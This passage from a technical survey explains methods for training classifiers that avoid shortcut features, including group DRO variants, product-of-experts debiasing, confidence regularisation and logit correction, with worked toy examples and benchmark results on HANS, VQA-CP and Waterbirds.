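The allowed distance is smaller for larger groups, as in the group adjustment. On Waterbirds it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Training follows the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, except that after drawing an example it shifts the features a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls them back if they have gone beyond the limit. It then uses the loss at the shifted point to update the group's weight and the network. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) follows a similar procedure but penalises larger shifts, whereas Jo and colleagues set a fixed limit.

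Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing the makeup of the rarest group between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in the training set and all wore them in the test set. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% for group DRO and 72.1% for the new method. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in the training set and seabirds in the test set, and group DRO scored 91.7% to the new method's 93.7%. On the original datasets the two methods nearly tied, at 90.6% and 90.8% on Waterbirds and 89.3% and 90.4% on CelebA.

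Oddly, both methods scored higher on the shifted Waterbirds test than on the original one. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark mislabelling three landbird species as waterbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO reaches 94.1% on the original test and the new method 95.1%. The correction changes group DRO's score by 3.5 points, about as much as the difference Sagawa and colleagues measured between upweighting and group DRO on the same benchmark.

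## Product of experts: training beside a model that knows only the shortcut

Product-of-experts (PoE) debiasing replaces the group labels of group DRO with a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the shortcut alone. Clark and colleagues first fit the bias-only model to the training data and freeze it, then train the main model on a loss that combines both models' predictions. At test time they use only the main model.

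### Bias-only models in practice

A useful bias-only model does well on the training data and badly wherever the shortcut fails. Clark and colleagues design each one by hand, so they must know the shortcut in advance. (Later methods replace this knowledge with a deliberately weak network.)

For VQA-CP v2, the bias-only model receives only the question type, one of 65 categories such as "What color is". The best it can do is assign each answer a probability close to its frequency among training questions of that type.

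For HANS, the bias-only model is a linear classifier with five inputs that describe word overlap. Three are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, and what percentage of them do. The other two are the average and maximum distance between words in one sentence and their closest match in the other, measured using word vectors, which place similar words near each other. Overlap can be used to separate entailment from "neutral" and "contradiction", but not to separate those two labels from each other, so Clark and colleagues make the model give them equal probability.

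Clark and colleagues also built bias-only models for two reading comprehension tests. In Adversarial SQuAD, each passage has an added sentence that closely resembles the question but does not answer it. The bias-only model scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. They created the other test, TriviaQA-CP, by removing all questions about people, or all questions about places, from the training data and testing on the kind they had removed. The bias-only model for this test uses only whether each word in the passage belongs to the name of a person, a place or something else.

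### Multiplying the two predictions

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the main model gives to class $k$, and $b_k$ the probability from the bias-only model. The combined prediction is their product, rescaled to sum to one:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

The softmax function exponentiates the scores in a list and divides each exponential by their sum. Training minimises the loss $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and updates only the main model.

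The cows and camels show why this discourages the shortcut. Suppose the background points to the correct animal in 95% of the training photographs, and the bias-only model gives the animal suggested by the background a probability of 0.95. Under ordinary training, a network that gives each animal a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. If it learns the background rule and also predicts 0.95, its loss falls to 0.199, so training favours the rule. Under PoE, the loss is already 0.199 when the main model predicts 0.5, because the bias-only model supplies the background rule. If the main model learns the rule as well, the combined prediction becomes 0.997. This slightly reduces the loss on the aligned photographs but greatly increases it on the conflicting ones, raising the average to 0.297.

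### The argument from Bayes' rule

Clark and colleagues justify the product by splitting the input $x$ into the shortcut $x_b$ and everything else, $x_r$. Terms that are the same for every label drop out when the probabilities are rescaled, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(y \mid x_b, x_r) &\propto p(y \mid x_r)\; p(x_b \mid y, x_r) && \text{(Bayes' rule)}\\
&= p(y \mid x_r)\; p(x_b \mid y) && \text{(independence)}\\
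&\propto p(y \mid x_r)\; \frac{p(y \mid x_b)}{p(y)} && \text{(Bayes' rule again)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The aim is a model of $p(y \mid x_r)$, the prediction from everything except the shortcut. It is usually impossible to train this model directly. Deleting word overlap from a pair of sentences, for example, would change their meaning. PoE fits the left-hand side instead. The bias-only model supplies $p(y \mid x_b)$, so the main model has to learn the remaining factor.

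Clark and colleagues ignore $p(y)$. Omitting it makes no difference in MultiNLI because the three labels are equally common, and in visual question answering they want to remove the preference for common answers anyway.

The second line is the weak point because it assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. For example, photographs of cows on sand would have to look like photographs of cows on grass in every respect except the background. If the cows on sand were mostly distant and blurred, the assumption would fail, and the main model could use the blur to detect when the background is misleading.

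The main model also receives the whole input, shortcut included, and only the loss steers it away from the shortcut. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, write the optimum as

$$p^*_k \propto \frac{P(y = k \mid x)}{b_k}$$

The optimal main model's prediction is proportional to the prediction from the full input divided by the bias-only model's prediction. This gives $p(y \mid x_r)$, the probability of the label given the non-shortcut features $x_r$, if the shortcut and non-shortcut features are independent given the label, the labels are equally common, and the bias-only model is accurate. Otherwise, the division doesn't fully remove the shortcut's influence.

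### What the gradient does

A network first computes logits $z_k$, its raw class scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Putting $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ into the product cancels the denominator, and the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \hat{p}_y = -z_y - \log b_y + \log \sum_j b_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat{p}_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

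where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same gradient with $p_k$ in place of $\hat{p}_k$. PoE therefore measures the error of the two models together and uses it to correct only one of them.

In the two-class example, when the main model gives both classes equal probability, the combined prediction equals the bias-only model's prediction. The correct class then gets a probability of 0.95 on aligned examples and 0.05 on conflicting ones. For each type of example, the table shows the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit, and that size multiplied by the type's share of the examples.

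| Examples | Share | Ordinary gradient | Times share | PoE gradient | Times share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 95% | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Conflicting | 5% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Aligned examples push the network towards the shortcut, and conflicting ones push it away. The push towards the shortcut is 19 times as strong under ordinary training, but under PoE the two are equal and cancel. If the main model nevertheless learns the background rule and outputs 0.95, the push away from the shortcut becomes 19 times as strong as the push towards it.

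The core feature points to the correct label in both sets, so the pushes on it add up. Their total is only 0.095, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training, so the network also learns the intended task from a weaker signal.

He, Zha and Wang (2019) arrived at the same method independently in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They add the two models' logits, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Their networks converged slowly under this loss, so they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four. They also pointed out that if the bias-only model gives every class the same probability, the gradient is that of ordinary training. If the bias-only model is certain and correct, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example.

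The researchers tested the method on SNLI, an inference dataset based on image captions, by adding one of the three label names to the start of every hypothesis. In the training data, this word matched the true label at a chosen rate and was otherwise random. In the test data, it was always random. At a rate of 0.9, networks with ordinary training lost about 20% of their accuracy. The largest loss with the new method was about 5%, although the bias-only model was a BERT classifier that read the whole hypothesis with no indication of which word was the shortcut. At a rate of 1.0, every method's accuracy fell to chance because the training data contained no examples in which the added word differed from the true label.

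### The learned mixin and its entropy penalty

PoE gives the bias-only prediction the same influence on every example, even where the rest of the input shows that the shortcut is unreliable. Clark and colleagues' variant, the learned mixin, makes that influence adjustable:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b), \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the output of the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector learned along with the other parameters. The logarithm keeps $g(x)$ positive, so training cannot reverse the bias-only prediction. When $g(x)$ is 1, the method is plain PoE, and when it is 0, the bias-only model has no effect.

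That last possibility is a loophole. The main model can learn the shortcut itself while $g(x)$ shrinks towards zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Clark and colleagues found that this does happen, and they added a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big), \qquad H(u) = -\sum_k u_k \log u_k$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all classes have equal probability. For a bias-only prediction of 0.95 against 0.05, it falls from 0.69 at $g = 0$ to 0.20 at $g = 1$ and 0.02 at $g = 2$, so the penalty pushes $g$ upwards. The strength $\lambda$ needs tuning, and Clark and colleagues chose values from 0.005 to 2.0 across datasets. They chose them on the test sets, which favours this variant in every comparison below.

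### Tests with artificial shortcuts

To see when each variant works, Clark and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to MultiNLI. Each hypothesis begins with a token "0", "1" or "2", one for each label. They made three versions of the training data:

- *Indicator*: the token matches the label 80% of the time.
- *Excluder*: the token matches the label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one label and leaves two.
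- *Dependent*: a second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first one is informative. In 80% of examples the last token is "0" and the first matches the label 90% of the time. In the other 20% the last token is "1" and the first is random.

The bias-only model receives only the first token. The main model is a recurrent network that compares the two sentences. As a baseline, Clark and colleagues also trained with plain reweighting, which multiplies the ordinary loss on each example by $1 - b_y$ and so gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right. The table gives accuracy on a challenge test set where the shortcut is random. The last row is for a network whose training data also had random tokens.

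| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 |
| Reweighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 |
| PoE | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 |
| Learned mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 76.77 | 77.90 | 75.79 |
| No shortcut in training | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 |

Reweighting fails on Excluder. The token rules out one of the three labels, and the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of just under 0.5 on nearly every example. Nearly all the weights are therefore about 0.5, and equal weights have no effect on training. PoE uses the bias-only model's probabilities for all three labels. The combined prediction already excludes the label that the token rules out, so the main model gains little by learning to exclude it too.

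On Dependent, which breaks the independence assumption, PoE does 7 points worse than training without the shortcut. The first token matches the label in about 79% of training examples, so the best the bias-only model can do is predict that label with about 79% confidence every time. This is badly overconfident when the last token is "1". The main model takes the last token as input, so it learns to correct for the overconfidence on these examples by lowering the score of the label that the first token indicates. The bias-only model is removed at test time, but the main model still makes this correction and is therefore biased against that label. It gave the label an average probability of 22.5% on these examples, whereas a network that ignored the first token would give about 33%.

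The formula for the optimum implies the opposite error when the last token is "0". The first token is then right 90% of the time, more often than the bias-only model predicts, so the main model should rely on the first token to make up the difference. Scores on an in-distribution test set, where the shortcut is intact, are consistent with this. The PoE network on its own reached 84.98%, against 78.86% for the network trained without a shortcut, so it was still using the first token.

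The learned mixin avoids most of the damage. Its $g(x)$ settled at 0.00 when the last token was "1" and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The label indicated by a random token got an average probability of 34.5%.

### Results on VQA-CP and reading comprehension

Real shortcuts seem to resemble Dependent more than Indicator. The table shows accuracy for VQA-CP v2, F1 (the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) for Adversarial SQuAD, and the percentage of exactly correct answers for TriviaQA-CP.

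| Training | VQA-CP v2 | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, places | TriviaQA-CP, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18 | 42.54 | 41.23 | 39.69 |
| Reweighting | 40.06 | 41.55 | 40.14 | 39.96 |
| PoE | 39.93 | 47.17 | 44.42 | 40.58 |
| Learned mixin | 48.69 | 42.25 | 41.15 | 41.31 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 52.05 | 51.84 | 47.77 | 44.37 |

On VQA-CP v2, PoE gains less than a point, while the learned mixin gains 9.5 points and the penalty adds another 3.4. The values of $g(x)$ suggest that this is because the rest of the question can be used to tell when the shortcut will fail, the same situation in which PoE did poorly in the artificial test. For example, "Is this a black bear?" and "Is this a photo or painting?" both belong to the question type "Is this a", whose most common answer is "no", but $g$ was 4.65 for the first and 0.00 for the second, where "no" makes no sense.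 Across the test data, $g(x)$ had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the expected accuracy of the bias-only model.

The loophole appeared on the reading tests. Without the penalty, $g(x)$ averaged 0.13 on Adversarial SQuAD and 0.25 on the questions about places, and the scores stayed at the level of ordinary training. With the penalty, the averages rose to 5.16 and 5.01.

The results in the SQuAD column also depend on knowing how the test was made. The sentences added to the test never share a pronoun or number with the question, so Clark and colleagues excluded pronouns and numbers from the bias-only model's overlap score. With a general overlap score, the learned mixin with penalty fell from 51.84 to 48.30 and PoE from 47.17 to 44.41.

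### Results on HANS

The order changes again when BERT is the main model. The averages below cover the three word-overlap rules, and Clark and colleagues ran each method eight times.

| Training | HANS | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40 | 98.4 | 26.4 | 84.24 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 83.54 |
| PoE | 67.92 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 82.97 |
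| Learned mixin | 64.00 | 98.1 | 29.9 | 84.29 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 66.15 | 96.1 | 36.2 | 83.97 |

Plain reweighting has the best overall score. The learned mixin, which was very effective on VQA-CP, scores almost the same as ordinary training. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs and suspect that the more complex methods increased this variation.

The overall score also understates how much PoE changes the network. The 5.5-point gain averages a 45-point rise where the overlap rule fails and a 34-point fall where it holds. After PoE training, BERT rejects more than a third of the true entailments in HANS, nearly all of which it accepted before. It distinguishes entailment from non-entailment better than before, but much of the improvement on the non-entailment half comes from answering "entailment" less often overall. With the recurrent network as the main model,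 the gains were small for every method, and PoE raised overall accuracy only from 50.58% to 53.69%.

### Weighting examples instead of multiplying predictions

The success of plain reweighting on HANS raises the question of whether the product is necessary. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, compared PoE with a more general weighting, the debiased focal loss:

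$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\gamma = 1$ gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$. In the two-class example, $\gamma = 1$ gives the aligned and conflicting sets equal total weight, as PoE does when the network assigns both classes equal probability. With $\gamma = 2$, the conflicting set gets 19 times the total weight of the aligned set, which trains the network against the shortcut.

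They trained the bias-only and main models at the same time instead of in two stages, and kept the bias-only loss from changing any layers the two models share. On HANS, BERT rose from 61.88% to 66.31% with PoE and to 69.26% with the focal loss. With $\gamma = 3$, chosen on the test set, the focal loss reached 71.95% but lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.51% to 82.76%. PoE did better than the focal loss on FEVER, where a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence and the shortcut is the wording of the claim. On a version of the test set that makes the claim alone uninformative, ordinary training scored 56.49%, the focal loss 64.02% and PoE 66.25%.

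PoE can handle several shortcuts by multiplying in a bias-only model for each. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined a word-overlap model with one that reads only the hypothesis, and reached 68.04% on HANS. On the MultiNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the combination reached 78.61%, compared with 77.55% for ordinary training. With the hypothesis-only model alone, HANS accuracy was 60.43%, slightly below ordinary training. On this evidence, PoE protects only against the shortcut that the bias-only model captures.

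When He and colleagues trained BERT beside a hypothesis-only model, its F1 on non-entailment for the general overlap rule in HANS rose from 7.8 to 79.8. Training beside a model built to capture overlap raised it to 70.9. The overlap model did better on the two narrower rules, with 41.2 against 23.7 on one and 61.0 against 40.8 on the other. BERT trained for twice as many epochs in these runs as in the ordinary ones, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

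Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten datasets that do not share SNLI's annotation patterns. After they tuned PoE's strength on each dataset, it improved accuracy on all ten, by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

A recent experiment published under the name PoE also weights the training examples. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) trained ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, for two epochs on the 549,367 training pairs of SNLI. The bias-only model had the same architecture but read only the hypothesis. Mathew divided each example's loss by $(\max_k b_k)^{1.5}$ and rescaled the weights to keep the average gradient the same size. Test accuracy was 89.30% with ordinary training and 89.10% with the weights, while the share of answers that matched the bias-only model's fell from 49.85%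 to 45.00%. On 150 test pairs with a negation word and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

This weighting depends on how confident the bias-only model is, whether or not it is right, so it also gives less weight to the conflicting examples on which that model is confidently wrong. The focal loss avoids this flaw. In the two-class example, every photograph would get the same weight, so training would not change.

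Mathew also reports the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model inconsistently, as 57.7% in some places and 45.80% in others. If both models were tested on the same pairs, a model with 57.7% accuracy would have to agree with one at 89.10% on at least 46.8% of them, so only the 45.80% figure fits. The curve that shows 1.5 to be the best exponent comes from a simulation, and Mathew reports no results on HANS or another standard challenge set.

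### The cost on in-distribution data

PoE usually lowers accuracy on in-distribution test data, as the MultiNLI column for HANS shows. Some loss is unavoidable because the shortcut helps on that data. He et al. also attribute the drop to lost training signal from every example that the bias-only model already solves. The size of the drop depends on the network. With their overlap model, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, while a simpler network that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. When they instead discarded every example that the bias-only model gets right, BERT's accuracy fell to 51.7%.

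Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, confirmed that the in-distribution accuracy PoE loses is mostly on examples that the bias-only model can solve. When they put the bias-only model back at test time, PoE recovered this accuracy but lost its gains on HANS.

An overconfident bias-only model can also teach the main model wrong answers. Suppose a photograph shows either a cow or a camel. The whole image makes "cow" 90% likely, and the grass background alone makes it 80% likely. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a 69% probability of "cow" from the animal itself, which is what the main model should learn. If the bias-only model instead assigns "cow" 95% from the grass, the same division gives 32%, and the main model learns to answer "camel". Xiong and colleagues proved that, for two equally common classes, the ideal PoE model departs from the best in-distribution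 answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the whole input justifies.

They therefore calibrate the bias-only model before the second stage, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right. For word overlap on MultiNLI, their better calibration method raised in-distribution accuracy from 82.8% to 84.1%, just below the 84.2% from ordinary training. HANS accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7%, although the uncalibrated runs had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Their hypothesis-only model was initially underconfident, and calibrating it lowered in-distribution accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%.

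Utama and colleagues dealt with the cost by changing the training targets. In their method, confidence regularisation, every example continues to teach the correct answer, but the network learns to be less sure of it when the shortcut would have been enough:

1. Train a teacher, a network identical to the main model, in the ordinary way and record its probabilities $\tau_k$ for each training example.
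2. Train a bias-only model and record the probability $\beta$ that it gives to the correct label.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities to $s_k = \tau_k^{1-\beta} / \sum_j \tau_j^{1-\beta}$.
4. Train the main model to reproduce them, with the loss $-\sum_k s_k \log p_k$.

Suppose the teacher gives "cow" a probability of 98%. For a cow on grass, with $\beta = 0.95$, the target becomes 55%. For a cow on sand, with $\beta = 0.05$, it stays at 98%. The softening never changes which class has the highest probability, so training still rewards the network for classifying the aligned examples correctly.

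On HANS, BERT scored 61.1% with ordinary training, 69.2% with PoE and 69.1% with confidence regularisation. On the MultiNLI test set, it scored 84.6% with ordinary training and 84.7% with confidence regularisation, while PoE lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Part of the improvement on HANS is unrelated to the shortcut, since training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities alone raised accuracy to 64.4%.

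Confidence regularisation works less well when the shortcut predicts the correct label for most of the training data. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions from Quora and tested it on PAWS, whose question pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of the Quora examples, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. As a result, most of the softened targets for Quora gave the two labels nearly equal probability. Accuracy on the non-duplicates in PAWS was 9.8% with ordinary training, 19.8% with confidence regularisation and 49.9% with PoE. Accuracy on the duplicates fell from 96.9% with ordinary training to 91.0% with confidence regularisation and 71.0% with PoE.

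Later experiments with BERT gave similar results. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, ran PoE and confidence regularisation five times on MultiNLI. Ordinary training scored 84.9% in-distribution and 62.4% out of distribution, compared with 83.8% and 69.7% for PoE and 84.7% and 71.9% for confidence regularisation. On the minority groups of CivilComments-WILDS, PoE scored higher than confidence regularisation, at 69.6% against 67.2%.

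Newer methods have reduced the loss of accuracy on MultiNLI more than they have raised the score on HANS. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) train a network to give similar predictions before and after they hide the words that influenced it most. They reach 68.6% on HANS, about the same as PoE in 2019, without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. The baseline score on HANS also varies between runs. Over five runs of BERT with ordinary training, Xiong and colleagues measured an average of 61.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

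## When the two objectives lead to the same model and when they do not

On a simple enough problem, group DRO and PoE lead to the same classifier. They lead to different classifiers when the bias-only model is miscalibrated or some groups are harder than others.

### A problem on which the methods agree

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common, using only two yes-or-no features. The shortcut feature is the background, which matches the correct animal in 95% of the training photographs. The core feature is the animal's outline, which matches in only 90% because some animals are partly hidden. The two features are independent given the label, so a misleading outline is equally likely on either background.

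Evidence from independent features adds on the log-odds scale. A feature that is right with probability $p$ contributes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log-odds of the animal it points to. The contribution is $\ln 19 = 2.94$ for the background and $\ln 9 = 2.20$ for the outline. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the background points to "cow" and $-1$ if it points to "camel", and let $c$ be the same for the outline. With unlimited data, ERM learns the log-odds of "cow"

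$$2.94\,s + 2.20\,c$$

and predicts "cow" when the sum is positive. The background wins whenever the two features disagree, so the classifier gets every aligned photograph right and every conflicting one wrong.

The other methods all remove the first term:

- *PoE.* An exact bias-only model supplies $2.94\,s$. The combined prediction is best when it equals the full sum, so the main model learns $2.20\,c$.
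- *Group balancing.* When each of the four groups has a quarter of the weight, the background points to the correct animal only half the time. Its log-odds are then zero.
- *Group DRO.* A classifier that uses $2.20\,c$ has the same loss, 0.325, in every group. No classifier has a lower mean loss over the four groups, and the highest of four numbers is never below their mean. The worst-group loss therefore cannot fall below 0.325 either.

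All three reach 90% accuracy in every group. The ERM classifier has a loss of 0.04 on aligned photographs and 1.54 on conflicting ones, and its average loss is 0.12 when the two are weighted by their training proportions. Removing the shortcut nearly triples the average loss and lowers in-distribution accuracy from 95% to 90%.

ERM fails here because the shortcut is more reliable than the core feature. If the outline were right 98% of the time, its log-odds would be 3.89, and ERM would follow it in every conflict. Real networks can rely on a shortcut even then. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, point to two reasons from earlier work. Gradient descent may learn an easy shortcut first and take a long time to move beyond it. ERM also tends to leave equal margins for common and rare groups, whereas a robust classifier needs a larger margin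 for the rare ones. (The margin is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit.)

### Errors in the bias-only model

The main model in PoE learns what the bias-only model leaves unexplained, so the bias-only model's errors appear in it with the opposite sign. If the bias-only model is overconfident and doubles its log-odds to 5.89 (a probability of 99.7% instead of 95%), the main model learns $-2.94\,s + 2.20\,c$ and predicts the opposite of what the background indicates on every photograph. If the log-odds are instead halved to 1.47 (a probability of 81%), the main model learns $1.47\,s + 2.20\,c$ and its predictions still follow the outline.

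| Training | Weight of background | Weight of outline | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.94 | 2.20 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Exact PoE, balancing or group DRO | 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| PoE, log-odds doubled | −2.94 | 2.20 | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| PoE, log-odds halved | 1.47 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The third classifier is useless, but it would get a perfect score on a challenge set of only conflicting examples. Something similar may have happened on HANS, where PoE made BERT reject many true entailments. Xiong and colleagues found that a word-overlap model with the same inputs as Clark and colleagues' model was overconfident.

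The fourth classifier still uses the background, although this does not show in its accuracy. Its loss is 0.13 on aligned photographs and 0.72 on conflicting ones, so group DRO would continue to change it. If the outline were right only 80% of the time, with log-odds of 1.39, the classifier would again follow the background when the two conflict.

In the original problem, the outline determines the prediction as long as the bias-only model's log-odds are between 0.75 and 5.14, which correspond to probabilities of 67.9% and 99.4%. The correct probability is 95%, so the outline stops determining the prediction if the bias-only model is overconfident by more than about 4 percentage points or underconfident by more than about 27.

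Xiong and colleagues proved a general version of this for the case of two equally common labels. Once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, the main model agrees with the core feature less often as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the core feature is less certain. They therefore expected calibration to matter most in language tasks, where people often disagree about the correct label. In their image experiments, calibration did not help consistently.

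They also tested calibration on FEVER, the claim-checking task, with a bias-only model that read only the claim. Their better calibration method cut the bias-only model's calibration error from 7.1 to 1.7 on the training data. PoE's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.9% on one test set and from 65.9% to 69.1% on another, both of which make the claim uninformative. On MultiNLI, they divided the bias-only model's logits by values from 0.7 to 1.5, a milder version of the doubling and halving above. In-distribution accuracy rose as the bias-only model became less confident.

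Even an exact bias-only model can cause errors in the main model if the features are not independent given the label, as in Clark and colleagues' "Dependent" test.

### Groups of unequal difficulty

All four groups in the toy problem are equally hard, so one classifier minimises both the mean and the maximum of their losses. Now suppose the fourth group is harder and training can lead to either of two models:

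| Model | Group losses | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.6 |

Balancing leads to model A, and group DRO leads to model B. Compared with model A, model B lowers the worst group's loss by 0.3 but raises the loss of every other group by 0.25. That may be worthwhile if the fourth group is hard because ordinary training gave it too little weight.

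This trade is bad if the group is hard because some of its labels are wrong. Suppose 29% of the labels in the fourth group are wrong at random. A network that gives the true animal a probability of 95% on every photograph in this group has a loss of about 0.9, although all its answers are correct. Lowering that probability to 71% reduces the loss to 0.6, the lowest possible value, without changing any answers. Group DRO would make this change even if it raised the losses in the other three groups.

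*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that group DRO ideally ends with equal losses in all groups, but only if the groups have equal label noise. Otherwise, either the network memorises the wrong labels or the losses stay unequal.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a small example to prove that one noisy distribution can determine which model is chosen, like the group with bad cameras in Słowik and Bottou's argument. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict the same number for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

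| Prediction | Loss on constant data | Loss on noisy data | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the highest loss selects 0.6, although 0.3 is much better on the constant data and hardly worse on the noisy data. To fix this, Agarwal and Zhang subtract the lowest achievable loss from each loss, as Słowik and Bottou suggested for groups. They call the difference *regret* and minimise the highest regret. Suppose the lowest achievable losses in the example with wrong labels are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The highest regret is then 0.3 for model A and 0.35 for model B, so this method selects model A instead of model B.

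Minimising the highest regret can also select the worse model. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 on the first distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on the second. Minimising the highest regret selects the second model. Group DRO selects the third, which is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second.

The lowest achievable losses are usually unknown, and estimating them takes extra training runs. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) introduces a method that avoids these runs and is nearly twice as fast as Agarwal and Zhang's. It achieved lower regret than group DRO on CelebA when each group had a different amount of added noise, but did slightly worse without the noise.

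Balancing limits the damage from noisy labels because a group's weight does not grow with its loss, but a small noisy group still gets as much weight as a large clean one. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* gives more weight to training examples whose features resemble those of a small reference set with correct labels and known groups, and does not use the loss to set the weights.

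### Logit correction and group-balanced accuracy

Liu and colleagues start from the score they want to maximise, group-balanced accuracy, and derive a loss for it. Let $a$ be the value of the shortcut and $P(y, a)$ the share of training examples in group $(y, a)$. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of inputs within that group as

$$P(x \mid y, a) = \frac{P(y, a \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(y, a)}$$

Since all groups count equally, predicting label $y$ for input $x$ contributes an amount proportional to $\sum_a P(y, a \mid x)/P(y, a)$, and the best classifier chooses the label with the largest sum. If the input shows its shortcut value $a_x$ unambiguously, only one term remains:

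$$\arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y, a_x)}$$

To train such a classifier, logit correction adds $\ln P(k, a_x)$ to the logit $z_k$ of each class $k$:

$$L = -\ln \frac{P(y, a_x)\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k P(k, a_x)\,e^{z_k}}$$

At the optimum, the corrected logits give $P(y \mid x)$. The network's logits before correction then equal $\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(y, a_x)$ plus a constant, so dropping the correction at test time gives the best classifier.

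In the toy problem, cows on sand are 2.5% of the photographs and camels on sand are 47.5%. For a photograph with sand, the correction therefore adds $\ln 19 = 2.94$ to the log-odds of "camel" over "cow" during training, so the network only has to learn the evidence from the outline.

This is the PoE loss with $b_k = P(k \mid a_x)$. The two corrections differ only by $\ln P(a_x)$, which is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. PoE with an exact bias-only model therefore optimises for group-balanced accuracy, provided each input has one clear shortcut value and the bias-only model uses nothing else. Clark and colleagues left the label frequencies $p(y)$ out of their formula. This trains the main model as if all labels were equally common, which suits group-balanced accuracy. The omission makes a real difference on CelebA, where most people are not blond.

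Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, analyse the same loss under the name logit adjustment. The two papers' arguments rely on these assumptions:

- Each input has exactly one shortcut value.
- The estimated group shares or label frequencies are accurate.
- The examples within each group come from the same distribution in training and testing.
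- The network is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and training finds the optimum.
- For logit adjustment, the ratio $P(y \mid x, a)/P(y \mid a)$ does not depend on $a$. The rest of the input must provide the same evidence whatever the shortcut's value.

Tsirigotis and colleagues prove only that training maximises a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy. They start with the harder task of predicting both the label and the shortcut value. A classifier cannot get both right more often than it gets the label right, so its accuracy on the harder task is a lower bound on its accuracy on the label. This bound may be far below the best achievable accuracy.

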